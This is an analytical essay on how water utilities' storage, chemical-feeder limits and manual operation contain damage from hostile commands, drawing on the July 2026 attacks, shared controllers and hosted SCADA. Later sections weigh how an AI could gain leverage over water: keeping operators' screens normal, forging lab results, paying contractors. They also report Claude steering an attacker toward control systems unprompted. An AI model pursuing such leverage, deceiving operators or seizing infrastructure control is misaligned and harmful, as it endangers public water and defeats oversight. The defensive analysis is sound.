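Laws and contracts can restrain only an AI that someone has deliberately installed. Storage tanks, small chemical feeders and hand-operated switches limit the damage from any wrong command, whether it comes from an AI, an intruder or a faulty sensor. In July 2026 attackers disrupted water utilities in several American states, testing these safeguards in many places at once.

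### How long stored water lasts

If a utility loses some or all of its supply, its stored water will last for:

T = V ÷ (D − Q)

V is the usable volume of water in the tanks, D is the rate at which customers use water, and Q is the rate at which any remaining pumps add it. Suppose a city of 200,000 people uses 80,000 cubic metres a day, or about 3,300 an hour, and stores 40,000 cubic metres. If all supply stops, the stored water lasts 12 hours. If one of the city's two treatment plants can still supply half the demand, it lasts 24 hours.

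The usable volume of stored water can be much smaller than the total. Water in a tower flows down to customers by gravity, but water in a ground-level reservoir often needs a pump. If half of the city's storage is at ground level and those pumps have stopped too, the city has only six hours of water.

Homes on high ground also lose pressure before a tower is empty. The usual emergency minimum of 20 pounds per square inch requires about 14 metres of water above the tap, so pressure at a house 12 metres below the bottom of the tank falls below the minimum while the tank still holds 2 metres of water.

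The tower's water level when someone notices the problem also matters. In the town of 1,000 people described earlier, the well pump stops when the level reaches 9 metres and starts again at 6. If someone disables the pump just after it stops, nothing looks wrong for seven hours, because the pump should be off. When the pump fails to restart, the tower still holds 180 cubic metres, enough for about 14 hours, or nearly 21 if residents then use 30% less water.

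### Limits on chemical doses

Storage gives less protection against a chemical overdose, because the treated water may already be on its way to customers. The feeder's maximum pumping rate limits how large an overdose can be. The town's well delivers 36 cubic metres an hour, so a chlorine dose of 1.5 milligrams per litre takes 0.43 litres of bleach an hour. If the feeder can pump at most 2 litres an hour, a command for the highest possible dose produces 6.9 milligrams per litre. A feeder limited to 0.8 litres an hour could produce only 2.8 milligrams per litre. The US limit is 4 milligrams per litre, averaged over a year.

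Some utilities also use a day tank, a small container that holds roughly one day's supply of a chemical. The town needs 3.6 litres of bleach a day. If the operator fills a 5-litre day tank by hand, the larger feeder running at full speed would empty it in two and a half hours, while the well pumped 90 cubic metres of water. If all that water mixed with 180 cubic metres of normally treated water in the tower, the mixture would contain about 3.3 milligrams of chlorine per litre. Homes on the pipe between the well and the tower would still receive the undiluted overdose.

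After that, the town would have no chlorine until somebody refilled the tank. A day tank limits overdosing but doesn't prevent underdosing. It also limits overdosing much less if an automatic pump refills it from a bulk tank and the same controller operates both pumps.

The best-known case of a dangerous dosing command may not have been an attack. In February 2021 an operator in Oldsmar, Florida, a city of about 15,000 people, saw the setpoint for sodium hydroxide rise from 100 parts per million to 11,100. Utilities use small amounts of this caustic chemical to make water less acidic. The operator immediately changed the setpoint back. The county sheriff announced that a hacker had raised it, but in 2023 the man who had been city manager at the time said an employee had probably made a mistake, and the FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion.

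Whatever the cause, the setpoint rose 111-fold, but the dose might not have risen as much. A feeder built to deliver up to five times the normal dose would have reached at most 500 parts per million, which is still a serious overdose. City officials also said that the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and that alarms would have detected the change in its acidity.

### Cut-outs and independent tests

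A cut-out stops equipment when conditions become unsafe. The Algemeiner's *How Iranian Cyber Sabotage Is Targeting US Water Systems* gives the example of a chemical pump that shuts off when the main water pump fails, so that undiluted chemical doesn't collect in the pipe. A hard-wired cut-out is safer than one programmed into the PLC, which an intruder might remove. An electrician can hard-wire this one by powering the chemical pump through a relay that supplies power only while the water pump is running.

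Most cut-outs protect people from unsafe water by stopping something, so they are less useful for keeping water flowing. In July 2025, a computer problem in Golden Valley, Minnesota, interrupted communication between the water systems of three neighbouring suburbs. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Perfect storm’ led to Twin Cities suburban boil water advisory* (2025) reports that two water towers closed as a precaution while a third was already out of service for repainting. The closures cut off the towers' stored water, pressure dropped, and all three suburbs told residents to boil their water. The mayor of one suburb said there was no evidence of hacking.

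Independent tests matter because an operator's screen can be wrong. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026), a federal advisory of 22 July 2026 warned that Iranian hackers had altered PLC programs in ways that could let equipment become unsafe without alerting operators. A handheld chlorine meter doesn't depend on the PLC or the screen. But if the operator comes once a day, an overdose that begins just after one visit could continue until the next, unless the feeder runs out first.

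Tests for bacteria take longer. Laboratories in the Golden Valley case had to incubate samples for 16 to 18 hours. A utility that loses pressure for a few hours may therefore have to tell customers to boil their water for a day or more, even if the water turns out to be safe.

### The July 2026 attacks

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers targeted more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. State officials said most of the confirmed attacks involved equipment for remote monitoring and control (Stengle and Tucker, 2026, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*). They counted a system as affected if investigators found malicious activity in its technology, whether or not customers lost water.

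Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, had one of the more serious disruptions. The mayor told MPR News that a plant operator noticed on Monday morning that the water tower needed filling but the well wasn't running (*Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems*, 2026). The attackers had shut down the controls for the well and the treatment plant. Staff isolated the affected equipment, restored a backup and restarted the plant within about 90 minutes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). Residents used water from the tower in the meantime, and the city asked them to use as little as possible for a few hours.

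Braham's tower usually holds enough water for two days, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026). That is about 1,020 cubic metres if each resident uses 300 litres a day. Average use over 90 minutes would take only 3% of the two-day supply. But the 90 minutes probably began when staff responded, and the well may have stopped hours earlier. The tower was already due for a refill, so it may have held less than usual. Asking residents to save water was sensible because staff didn't yet know how long the repair would take.

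Plymouth, a suburb of Minneapolis with about 80,000 people, had a wider but milder disruption. At about 12:30 a.m. on Monday, 14 lift stations went offline and two water towers stopped sending readings, according to CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026). The city disconnected its equipment from outside networks, switched to manual operation, and sent extra staff to check the towers and lift stations. It restored communications on Tuesday afternoon, about a day and a half after the attack, and reported no effect on water levels or quality.

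Plymouth's public works director said sewage could have entered basements if the lift stations had stopped pumping and nobody had noticed. The lift station in the earlier example began to spill 40 minutes after its pumps stopped. If a crew needs 15 minutes to drive to a station and check it, each crew can check only two stations in 40 minutes, so the city would need seven crews to check all 14 in time. Plymouth had more time if only the communications had failed and the pumps kept running under local control.

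Other states reported attacks over the following days, including on two New Jersey towns, Woodbine and Cape May. In Georgia, Columbus Water Works disclosed a breach that did not affect service, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia water systems were hacked* (2026). A more damaging failure occurred in the state's Clayton County, whose water authority serves more than 250,000 people. WABE's *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies* reports that a pump station failed there at around 1 am on 27 July, leaving some customers with low pressure or no water. Crews restored pressure by about 4 am, but the authority didn't lift its boil-water advisory until the next day. It later said that unauthorised cyber activity "may have caused or contributed to the disruption".

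| Place | What failed | Effect on customers | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braham, Minnesota | Controls for the well and treatment plant | A request to use less water for a few hours | Plant restarted in about 90 minutes |
| Plymouth, Minnesota | Communications with two towers and 14 lift stations | None reported | Communications back in about a day and a half |
| South St. Paul, Minnesota | Some automatic controls | None reported | Staff ran the equipment by hand |
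| Woodbine, New Jersey | Phone communication with the water system | None reported | Staff reactivated the system by hand over a "few bad hours" |
| Clayton County, Georgia | A pump station, possibly because of an attack | Low pressure or no water for some, then a boil-water advisory | Pressure back in about three hours; advisory lifted the next day |

The full extent of the attacks is still uncertain. By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI. By 5 August, reports had come from at least 12 states, according to CBS News sources in *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026). Later in August, CISA said attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the sector during July. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) calls this the first public federal count for this wave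 of attacks.

CISA counted the systems that attackers targeted, and the attackers may not have gained control of all of them. If each was a separate community water system, 100 systems would be about 0.2% of the national total. The attackers also chose equipment that was easy to reach. Many victims had similar controllers, so a single weakness could affect unconnected utilities.

WNOV 860 (2026) reported that Minnesota had named only four of its 30 or so affected systems and classified the rest as nonpublic. Braham had to tell residents that its plant was offline, so the named cities may have had worse disruptions than the others. But the unnamed systems could also have had serious failures that customers didn't notice.

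### What decided how serious an attack was

On 30 July the FBI and EPA published a notice about the attacks, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The agencies found that the severity of an attack depended on the PLC's model and function, whether it only monitored equipment or operated it, and whether staff could switch to manual operation.

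These factors explain much of the difference between Braham and Plymouth. Braham lost its water supply when the controls for its well and treatment plant stopped working. Plymouth lost contact with far more sites, but its pumps either kept working or restarted under manual control, so no loss of water or sewage service was reported. The number of affected devices isn't a good measure of the harm, because losing one PLC that runs a town's only well matters more than losing a dozen that report tank levels.

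The failure in Clayton County is harder to explain because investigators hadn't confirmed that an attack caused it. Customers lost pressure even though crews fixed the problem in about three hours, which suggests that too little water was stored where it was needed. Where pumps supply an area directly, with no tower as backup, pressure can fall within minutes. A small city with one well and a large tower may be better protected than part of a county system that serves 250,000 people.

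Manual operation seems to have prevented much worse results. WaterWorld's *What recent cyberattacks reveal about securing water utility OT* reports that most of the affected utilities credited manual operation with keeping their water safe. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, a commentary from a Washington research institute, says manual overrides and backup water prevented severe effects such as flooding. But the FBI and EPA had received reports of flooding and pressure loss. An analyst at WaterISAC said the attacks had led to boil-water notices and forced some utilities into "sustained manual operations".

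Low automation may also have helped some utilities. Cape May's mayor told 6abc that most of the city's systems were neither automated nor online, which "really saved us" (*2 Cape May County, New Jersey towns targeted in water system hack*). This is plausible, but the mayor had an interest in reassuring residents, and many utilities with more automation also kept their water flowing.

### Who carried out the attacks

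American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was probably responsible for the Minnesota attacks, but they had not reached a definite conclusion by the end of July. The United States and Iran had been at war since 28 February, and federal agencies had warned in April and again on 22 July that Iranian hackers were targeting water utilities. President Trump dismissed the idea that Iran was involved and blamed Minnesota's government.

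*Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that the US government still hadn't officially named a culprit on 12 August, and that no known Iranian hacking group had claimed the attacks. However, CSIS says that CyberAv3ngers, a group with suspected links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, did claim them. A claim would be weak evidence anyway, because such groups gain publicity by exaggerating what they have done.

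On 24 August the US Treasury sanctioned five Iranians over attacks on infrastructure and other targets, according to Route Fifty's *Treasury sanctions Iranian hackers tied to critical infrastructure breaches* (2026). The sanctions don't establish that those five people attacked the water systems in July. In late November, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) still described the attacks as "Iran-linked". Iran remains the leading suspect, but no public finding has settled the question.

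An AI with the same access would have faced the same tanks, feeders and switches. But the July attacks may not show how well these safeguards would work against a more capable attacker. WaterISAC's analyst described the tactics as unsophisticated, and many of the attacks were obvious within hours because equipment stopped reporting. An attacker who kept the screens looking normal could have delayed the move to manual operation.

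### When manual operation is too slow

Richmond, Virginia, lost most of its water supply in January 2025 without any attack. The city has about 230,000 residents and also sells water to neighbouring counties. Its treatment plant lost power during a winter storm on 6 January. According to an investigation for the city by the engineering company HNTB, the equipment that should have switched the plant to a second power line failed, and so did backup batteries for the controls.

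The pumps stopped, but water kept flowing through the filters. It flooded the plant's lower level and damaged pumps and electrical equipment. Workers restored power within hours, but by then the plant needed repairs. Pressure fell across the city, and residents had to boil their water until 11 January.

Manual operation can fail in this way even if every valve has a handwheel. Suppose 10,000 cubic metres an hour flow through a plant's filters and there are 5,000 cubic metres of free space below them. When the pumps stop, the space fills in 30 minutes. If there are 20 valves and each takes ten minutes to close, two workers need 100 minutes to close them all. To prevent the flood, the plant would need seven workers who already knew what to do, or valves that closed automatically when the power failed.

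Virginia's health department concluded that Richmond could have avoided the crisis and criticised both the city's preparation and its equipment. The failure did more harm than any publicly known attack in July 2026. It also shows that the length of a fault doesn't predict the length of the disruption it causes. An AI that caused a similar flood could lose access to the plant within an hour and still leave a city without normal water service for days.

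Large networks can also lose pressure before available staff know where to go. In May 2026 an electrical fault stopped two pumps at Atlanta's Hemphill plant, leaving only one running. Axios' *Council members blast delays in boil water advisory alerts* (2026) reports that crews couldn't identify the affected areas before pressure fell low enough to require a boil-water advisory.

### How long a small crew can continue

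Some utilities have managed without their usual controls for much longer than Braham's 90-minute outage. In March 2026, staff in Minot, North Dakota, ran a treatment plant by hand for about 16 hours after ransomware hit a server, according to DysruptionHub (2026). Officials said the water remained safe.

Braham kept its plant disconnected from the internet after restarting it. Its public works department has two people, and they had to be inside the plant to change the treatment, the mayor said in the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). To keep one of them there around the clock, each would have to work 84 hours a week. A small plant doesn't normally need constant attention, but two people would struggle to cover for illness, holidays or a broken main. The mayor said hiring another person would strain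 the city's budget.

Simultaneous failures are harder to handle, especially for contractors. A contractor might look after eight wells like the one in the town of 1,000 people. If the automatic controls fail at all eight, someone has to switch each pump on and off by hand. The pump takes nearly four hours to raise the tower's level from 6 metres to 9, and the town uses that water in about seven hours. Each well therefore needs two visits every 11 hours, or about 35 visits a day for all eight. At 25 minutes per visit, including the drive, that is more than 14 hours of work a day, spread across day and night.

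The contractor could reduce this to about 15 visits a day by filling each tower to 10 metres and letting it fall to 3. But then a tower at its lowest level would have only seven hours of water left, so one late visit could leave a town without water. Utilities often lend each other staff and equipment in emergencies. That works well after a local storm, but if dozens of utilities fail on the same morning, the neighbours may need their own crews. Technicians who repair control systems may also get calls from many customers at once.

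The evidence on operators' skills is less clear. In the Massachusetts survey described earlier, about two-thirds of the utilities that answered the question practised manual operation at least once a year. The July attacks are encouraging, because many utilities had no warning and still switched to manual operation successfully. However, most of the equipment described in public accounts was wells, towers and lift stations, which are fairly simple to run by hand. Choosing a coagulant dose during a flood takes more judgement, especially for operators who are out of practice.

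The FBI and EPA advise utilities to practise manual operation, test their backups, and check a backup for malicious changes before restoring it. A full water tower gives a utility more time for that check. A utility with only an hour of water left may have to choose between restoring an unchecked backup and running out of water.

A utility can manage with fewer staff if it falls back to local automatic control instead of hand operation. If each of the contractor's eight wells had a pressure or float switch independent of the PLC, staff could disconnect the PLC and let the switch start and stop the pump at set pressures or water levels. They would still have to visit every site to make the change and again later to check it, but not every few hours. They would also have to test the switches often enough to know that they work.

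Other operators have avoided the problem by not installing remote control. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had left it out of his own wastewater system because keeping it updated and secure would take too much money, time and expertise. That protects the equipment from remote commands, but someone has to drive there whenever a setting needs to change.

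## What separate utilities share: controllers, modems, suppliers and operators

The utilities that attackers hit in July 2026 had different owners, staff and water sources, but many used the same kind of controller and connected it to the internet in the same way. Legally separate utilities can fail together when they share equipment or a service.

Suppose 40 towns each use the same model of PLC to run a well. Someone who learns how to misuse that model in one town can use some of that knowledge in the other 39, but still has to reach each PLC separately. If the towns instead operate their wells through one company's website, someone using an account with authority over every customer could command all 40 pumps with little more work than it takes to command one.

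### Controllers

A few manufacturers, including Rockwell Automation, Siemens and Schneider Electric, supply many of the PLCs in water and sewage plants. Anyone who takes over a PLC can stop or misdirect the equipment it runs, which may be one well pump or a whole treatment process.

Attackers can choose their targets by equipment brand. In November 2023 hackers took over a controller made by the Israeli company Unitronics at a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and displayed an anti-Israel message. They also hit other American water utilities that used Unitronics equipment.

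Forescout, a cybersecurity company, found 2,844 Rockwell controllers in the United States that were reachable over the public internet on 3 August 2026. About two-thirds were MicroLogix 1400s and 1100s, two small models that the FBI and EPA also named in their notice about the July attacks. These figures don't measure market share, because a small controller at a remote well is more likely to have its own modem than a large one inside a city plant.

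The most exposed brand also varies by country. *CISA Alert* (2026), by the internet-scanning company Censys, counts 4,148 exposed Rockwell devices worldwide, 71% of them in the United States. It also counts 4,117 exposed Siemens controllers of one model, 86% of them in Greece, Spain, Italy and Austria.

A flawed controller model can stay in use for a long time. IBM notes that a working controller may remain in service for 20 years or more. Rockwell discontinued the MicroLogix 1100 controller in 2022, and Forescout expects no further security fixes for it.

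### How many controllers are exposed

The highest recent count of exposed Rockwell devices in the United States is more than twice the lowest. Censys' *Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLC Exposure* (2026) gives the April count. *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (Cheek, 2026), an analysis by a researcher at the security company Flare, gives the lowest.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Exposed Rockwell devices in the US |
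|---|---|---|
| Censys | 7 April | 3,891 |
| Censys | 30 July | 2,945 |
| Forescout | 3 August | 2,844 |
| Cheek | July to early August | 1,512 |

Some of the difference comes from how each scanner recognises a device. Cheek also removed decoys, which researchers put online to attract and study hackers.

There are more devices than sites, because one site may have several. In a sample of 434 American devices, Cheek found 285 groups with neighbouring internet addresses, or about 1.5 devices per group. Applying that ratio to Censys's July count gives about 1,900 separate installations. Cheek estimates 1,600 to 2,100, with moderate confidence because the sample wasn't random.

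All of these counts include factories and other industries that use the same controllers. If all 1,600 to 2,100 installations belonged to different community water systems, those systems would make up 3% to 4% of the national total. The true share of systems with exposed Rockwell equipment at any one moment must be lower.

Cheek found 2,810 reachable devices in a month of collection, almost twice as many as in a single count, because many devices connect only some of the time. That would put the upper limit over a month at roughly 6% to 8% of community systems. These figures also leave out other manufacturers' controllers and any equipment that an intruder could reach through a utility's office network.

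Forescout reports that the number of exposed Rockwell controllers worldwide fell from 7,814 in March 2020 to 4,169 in June 2026. Censys's American count fell by 24% between April and July 2026, but Cheek warns that intermittent connections could explain part of that drop.

Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* gives a count for water alone. In October 2024, the company found nearly 400 online control screens for American water facilities, all running the same software. Forty of them let anyone with a web browser operate the equipment. Censys told EPA and the software's vendor, and utilities secured 24% of the systems within nine days and 58% within a few weeks. By May 2025, outsiders could still view or control fewer than 6%. Shared software helped the defenders because they could work with one vendor instead of hundreds.

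### Modems and mobile networks

Most exposed controllers in the United States connect through a cellular modem. The American carriers Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile account for 59% of the exposed Rockwell devices that Censys found worldwide in July. Cheek notes that management software from two modem brands, Sierra Wireless and Cradlepoint, appears on about 36% of them. A flaw in either brand's modems could therefore affect utilities that use different controllers.

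Someone who takes over a modem can cut off the operator's remote access and may be able to send commands to the controller behind it. A mobile carrier has less direct control over the equipment. If its network fails, operators in many towns can't monitor their tanks remotely, but each PLC can keep following its existing setpoints. A carrier can also help protect many utilities at once by moving their modems to a private network.

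In the cities that attackers targeted in July, Forescout found 22 exposed Rockwell controllers, 19 of them on the same carrier's network. Fifteen of the 22 were in one city and had neighbouring addresses and similar serial numbers, so they may all have belonged to one customer. The concentration on one network therefore doesn't show that the carrier was at fault.

Utilities may not know they have these modems. In its July alert, CISA warned that vendors or integrators may have installed some without documenting them. Cole Dutton, a cybersecurity analyst at EPA, said many of the utilities the agency contacted didn't know their devices were exposed, according to MeriTalk. An operator who believes a well has no remote connection won't think to disconnect the well during an attack.

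### Hosted SCADA

With hosted SCADA, an outside company runs the control software on its own computers, and the utility's staff use it through a website or phone app. This suits small utilities that can't maintain their own servers. High Tide Technologies, one such company, says its customers need no technical expertise because it configures the screens for them.

Mission Communications' *Real-time monitoring and control for water and wastewater systems* describes a more complete package that includes equipment for each site, the mobile connection and automatic software updates. Operators can use it to control pumps and change setpoints remotely. A hosted service could therefore change when pumps run at every site where the customer has enabled remote control.

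Mission Communications says it has more than 3,500 utility customers in the United States and Canada. That number equals about 7% of American community water systems, but the actual share is lower because some of the customers are Canadian and others may handle only sewage. High Tide has more than 1,700 customers across North, Central and South America. It recently became part of Xylem, a large water technology company, when Xylem bought a pump manufacturer.

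If Mission's customers were average-sized American community systems, they would serve about 22 million people, more than American Water and Essential Utilities would serve after their merger. The true number could be much lower, because hosted SCADA appeals especially to small utilities. A customer may also use the service only to monitor a few lift stations.

An operator's account normally needs access to only one utility. The provider's staff need wider access to maintain the service and help customers, so an intruder could probably do the most with their accounts. Mission offers security features including a second login check, limits on what each user can do, and activity logs. A specialist company may protect a village's controls better than the village could. But if an intruder got past the company's protections, the effects could reach many customers on the same day. Only each site's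 equipment and its staff's ability to run the pumps by hand would limit those effects.

Hosted SCADA could also be the easiest way for small utilities to hand control to AI. A provider could include a model that chooses setpoints in its next software update, and towns that would never buy their own AI could start using it. Purecontrol's aeration software already serves about 500 sewage plants from the company's computers.

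### Integrators and contract operators

A system integrator is an engineering company that programs PLCs, designs operators' screens and installs communications equipment. Towns in the same region often hire the same one. Reusing a design saves money and makes repairs easier, but it also repeats any mistakes.

The FBI and EPA found similarities in the network setups that outside companies had provided to several victims of the July attacks, and warned that such similarities could help an attacker succeed against more targets. One organisation found altered PLC programs at several sites. Cheek believes that integrators and vendors installed a substantial share of the exposed Rockwell devices, but scans can't show who owns or installed them.

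How much an integrator's customers share depends on how the integrator sets up and maintains their controls. Suppose one integrator has set up the controls in 30 towns of 3,000 people each. An intruder would have to break into each town separately if the passwords were all different, but if the towns shared one password, getting into the first would make the other 29 much easier to enter. If the integrator also keeps a permanent connection to every town for maintenance, a single computer in its office could control equipment that serves 90,000 people.

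Contract operating companies, like those that supply more than half of France's population, can change doses, setpoints and pump schedules as part of their normal work. How much they could control at once depends on whether they connect the plants. A company with one control room for 50 plants might have a central account that can stop the pumps at all of them, but a contractor who drives between eight isolated wells does not.

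A contract operator also employs the people who would restore service by hand. If an attack disabled its computers and phones along with its customers' controls, crews might not know which town to visit first. Towns with separate operators would have separate crews, although a small town's crew might be only one or two people.

### Power and chemicals

An electricity supplier can stop pumps in many towns at once, although it can't change a chlorine setpoint. In February 2021 a winter storm caused widespread power cuts and burst pipes in Texas. More than 1,000 public water systems, together serving over 14 million people, reported disruptions. Most of these systems had no shared controls through which one system could have disabled the others.

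Stored water and backup generators can keep a utility running through a short power cut, but a district without a water tower needs its generator to start immediately. An AI that controlled an electricity grid could therefore have more leverage over water than one that controlled a single large water utility, even if every water utility had excellent security.

A chemical shortage usually takes longer to affect customers. In June 2021 an electrical failure stopped production at a chlorine plant in Longview, Washington, and threatened supplies to water and sewage utilities along the West Coast. Some Oregon cities asked residents to use less water while suppliers looked for chlorine elsewhere.

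The town of 1,000 people described earlier uses 3.6 litres of bleach a day, so a 200-litre drum lasts almost eight weeks, although the bleach slowly weakens. A city plant that uses 1,500 kilograms of coagulant a day would finish a 20-tonne delivery in about 13 days. Those stocks give utilities time to find another supplier, unless the same event has disrupted every supplier. An AI that controlled one chemical company's deliveries would have some leverage over its customers, but it would need to withhold supplies for days or weeks.

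### The falling cost of each target

Small utilities have long had some protection because attacking each one took skilled labour and affected few people. The cost of a campaign can be written as:

Total cost = F + N × c

F is the one-off effort needed to learn about the equipment and prepare tools, N is the number of sites, and c is the effort needed at each site. Shared equipment mainly reduces c, because an attacker can reuse the work from one site at the next. A shared service can reduce the number of separate intrusions to one.

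Reaching a million people would take about 833 average small systems. If each took a skilled person 40 hours at $100 an hour, the total cost would be $3.3 million, plus preparation. The work would take one person almost 17 years. If AI reduced the cost to $200 per system, the total would fall to about $167,000. Many copies of the AI could also work at once.

The $200 figure is hypothetical, because nobody has published a cost for attacking water systems in this way. But *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. The median run cost $168 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*,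 2026). A water utility's network could be easier or harder to enter than the simulated one, and an attacker who got in would still have to gain control of the pumps.

Speed also matters, because other utilities learn of the threat from the first failures. Federal agencies published alerts within three days of the main attacks in July. If each site took 40 hours of work, ten people would finish only six sites in three eight-hour days. An AI that worked on hundreds of sites in parallel could reach many more before the alerts, but so could a human team that secretly prepared its access over several months.

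Evidence from actual attacks is recent and covers the whole economy. In September 2026, experts had not yet seen a large rise in attacks to match the growing number of software fixes (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The agency thinks AI has increased attackers' speed and scale and reduced their costs (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*), but the attackers were still exploiting familiar weaknesses.

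Attackers may soon be able to do without the newest commercial models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an AISI estimate that models anyone can download are four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills. The downloadable models are also much cheaper to run, and users can easily bypass their safeguards. If that gap holds, one could match GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber skills by the middle of 2027.

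### The intrusion in Monterrey

In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey metropolitan area in Mexico, as part of a wider campaign against Mexican government organisations. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, describes how the attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the data. Dragos examined more than 350 of the files that another company, Gambit Security, had recovered from the campaign.

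The attacker asked Claude to explore the office network. Claude found a server that connected the network to the utility's industrial systems, identified it as important and looked for ways to get in. The attacker hadn't asked it to look for control systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Claude tried to log in, but every attempt failed. The attacker moved on to stealing data elsewhere, and Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control systems.

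The case supports part of the cost argument. Dragos saw no sign that the attacker knew much about industrial equipment, yet Claude identified the relevant server within hours of gaining access to the office network. It also wrote and revised the attacker's software much faster than Dragos would expect from a person. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) concludes that AI lets a wider range of people target a utility's controls.

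But Claude never had to work out which command would stop a pump or how long the city's tanks would last. Dragos wrote that current models provided no new industrial capabilities and that it wasn't seeing autonomous AI attacks on industrial systems. Models have improved considerably since January. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that utilities need more than firewalls and passwords. The failed logins are, however, consistent with its advice to keep those basic protections.

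### Local knowledge and cheaper defence

An attacker who knows how to get into a controller may not know what it runs. An output that starts the well pump in one town may start a chlorine feeder in the next, even if both towns use the same model of PLC. Tanks, pipes and hand-operated valves also differ. To produce a precise effect in many towns, an attacker would have to understand each town's system. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told SecureWorld that this variety and the dispersal of water systems keep an attack on one small utility from becoming a broad public threat.

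Local differences give less protection against crude disruption. Many of the July attackers locked operators out of their controllers or disconnected the devices, which took little knowledge of pumps or treatment. They also had little control over the results, which ranged from lost readings to Braham's shutdown. An AI that wanted dependable leverage would need to know beforehand which of these results an attack on a particular utility would cause.

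AI could make local knowledge easier to acquire, since a model can read manuals, labels on operators' screens and notes in a PLC's program. If an integrator has used the same design in 30 towns, much of what the model learns in one will apply to the rest. In Cooling Tower, an AISI simulation of an attack on industrial controls, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. But AISI gave the model initial access to an undefended network. A real utility may also have a valve that someone closed years ago and never recorded, so even a complete set of computer files could mislead the AI.

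Defenders could also use AI to compare a PLC's program with an approved copy, look for forgotten modems, or explain an alert to an operator with no security training. The head of the NCSC said AI was helping software companies find and fix flaws faster than ever, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. A small utility benefits only if somebody installs the fix, and the manufacturer of a discontinued controller may never provide one.

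Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. At a water plant, an attacker's AI can fail many times with little consequence, but a defensive AI that disconnects the wrong device could stop the town's pump. So the utility may want a person to approve each defensive action, which slows the response. A hosted SCADA provider could spread the cost of employing that person over thousands of customers.

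Many useful defences don't require AI or much money. EPA (2026) says improvements often involve changing procedures rather than buying expensive equipment, and it offers utilities free security assessments. The FBI and EPA advise operators to keep the key switch on a PLC in its "run" position, which blocks changes to the program. If the switch is physical, someone has to visit the site to turn it back. But the switch doesn't necessarily stop an intruder from sending start and stop commands that the program accepts.

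## Whether fragmentation and low automation limit what an AI could gain

There is a simple argument that an AI could gain little leverage over water:

1. An AI needs equipment it can command, and most utilities have very little.
2. It needs to affect many people, and dividing the service among tens of thousands of utilities prevents that.
3. The effects of its commands must outlast people's efforts to undo them, and staff who can run the equipment by hand will undo them quickly.
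4. An AI could therefore gain little leverage over the sector.

The factors in the first three premises multiply, so any one of these premises would support the conclusion if it held everywhere. To reject the argument, a critic has to find places where all three premises fail and that together serve many people. The argument is strong for a village well with a float switch, but much weaker for large cities and for companies that control equipment in many towns.

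### Does an AI need equipment it can command?

The first premise may be true of most utilities, but most people don't get their water from a typical one. If the Massachusetts survey is a fair guide, at least three-quarters of people on community water get it from a utility with SCADA.

An AI might also act through people. Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, summarises the abilities that Nick Bostrom imagined a very capable AI might have. They include breaking into software across the world, manipulating people and quickly making money. Only the first requires connected equipment. Karnofsky is discussing power in general, but the other two abilities could also be used against water utilities. For example, an AI could persuade the operator of a hand-run well to shut it down by sending them a forged laboratory result, or pay a contractor to change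 a setting.

Deceiving an operator is less dependable than issuing a direct command, because the operator could phone the laboratory or retest the water. Deception also becomes harder to repeat once utilities hear about the first case. Low automation therefore makes an AI's task harder but not impossible.

The premise that fragmentation and low automation limit what an AI could gain is more convincing when people grant the AI control than when it seizes control, because an intruder can use a utility's SCADA system even if the utility has never installed AI.

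### Does fragmentation keep an AI from reaching many people?

Fragmentation keeps many failures local because neighbouring water systems are not usually connected. But 400 to 600 systems supply half the people on community water, so an AI could ignore almost all the others and still reach a large part of the population.

One large utility can matter more than dozens of small ones. The boil-water advisory in Clayton County, Georgia, in July 2026 affected about 300,000 customers, according to Cyware, a cybersecurity company. The attacks on more than 30 systems in Minnesota that month led to no such advisories. The comparison holds whether or not an attack caused the Georgia failure.

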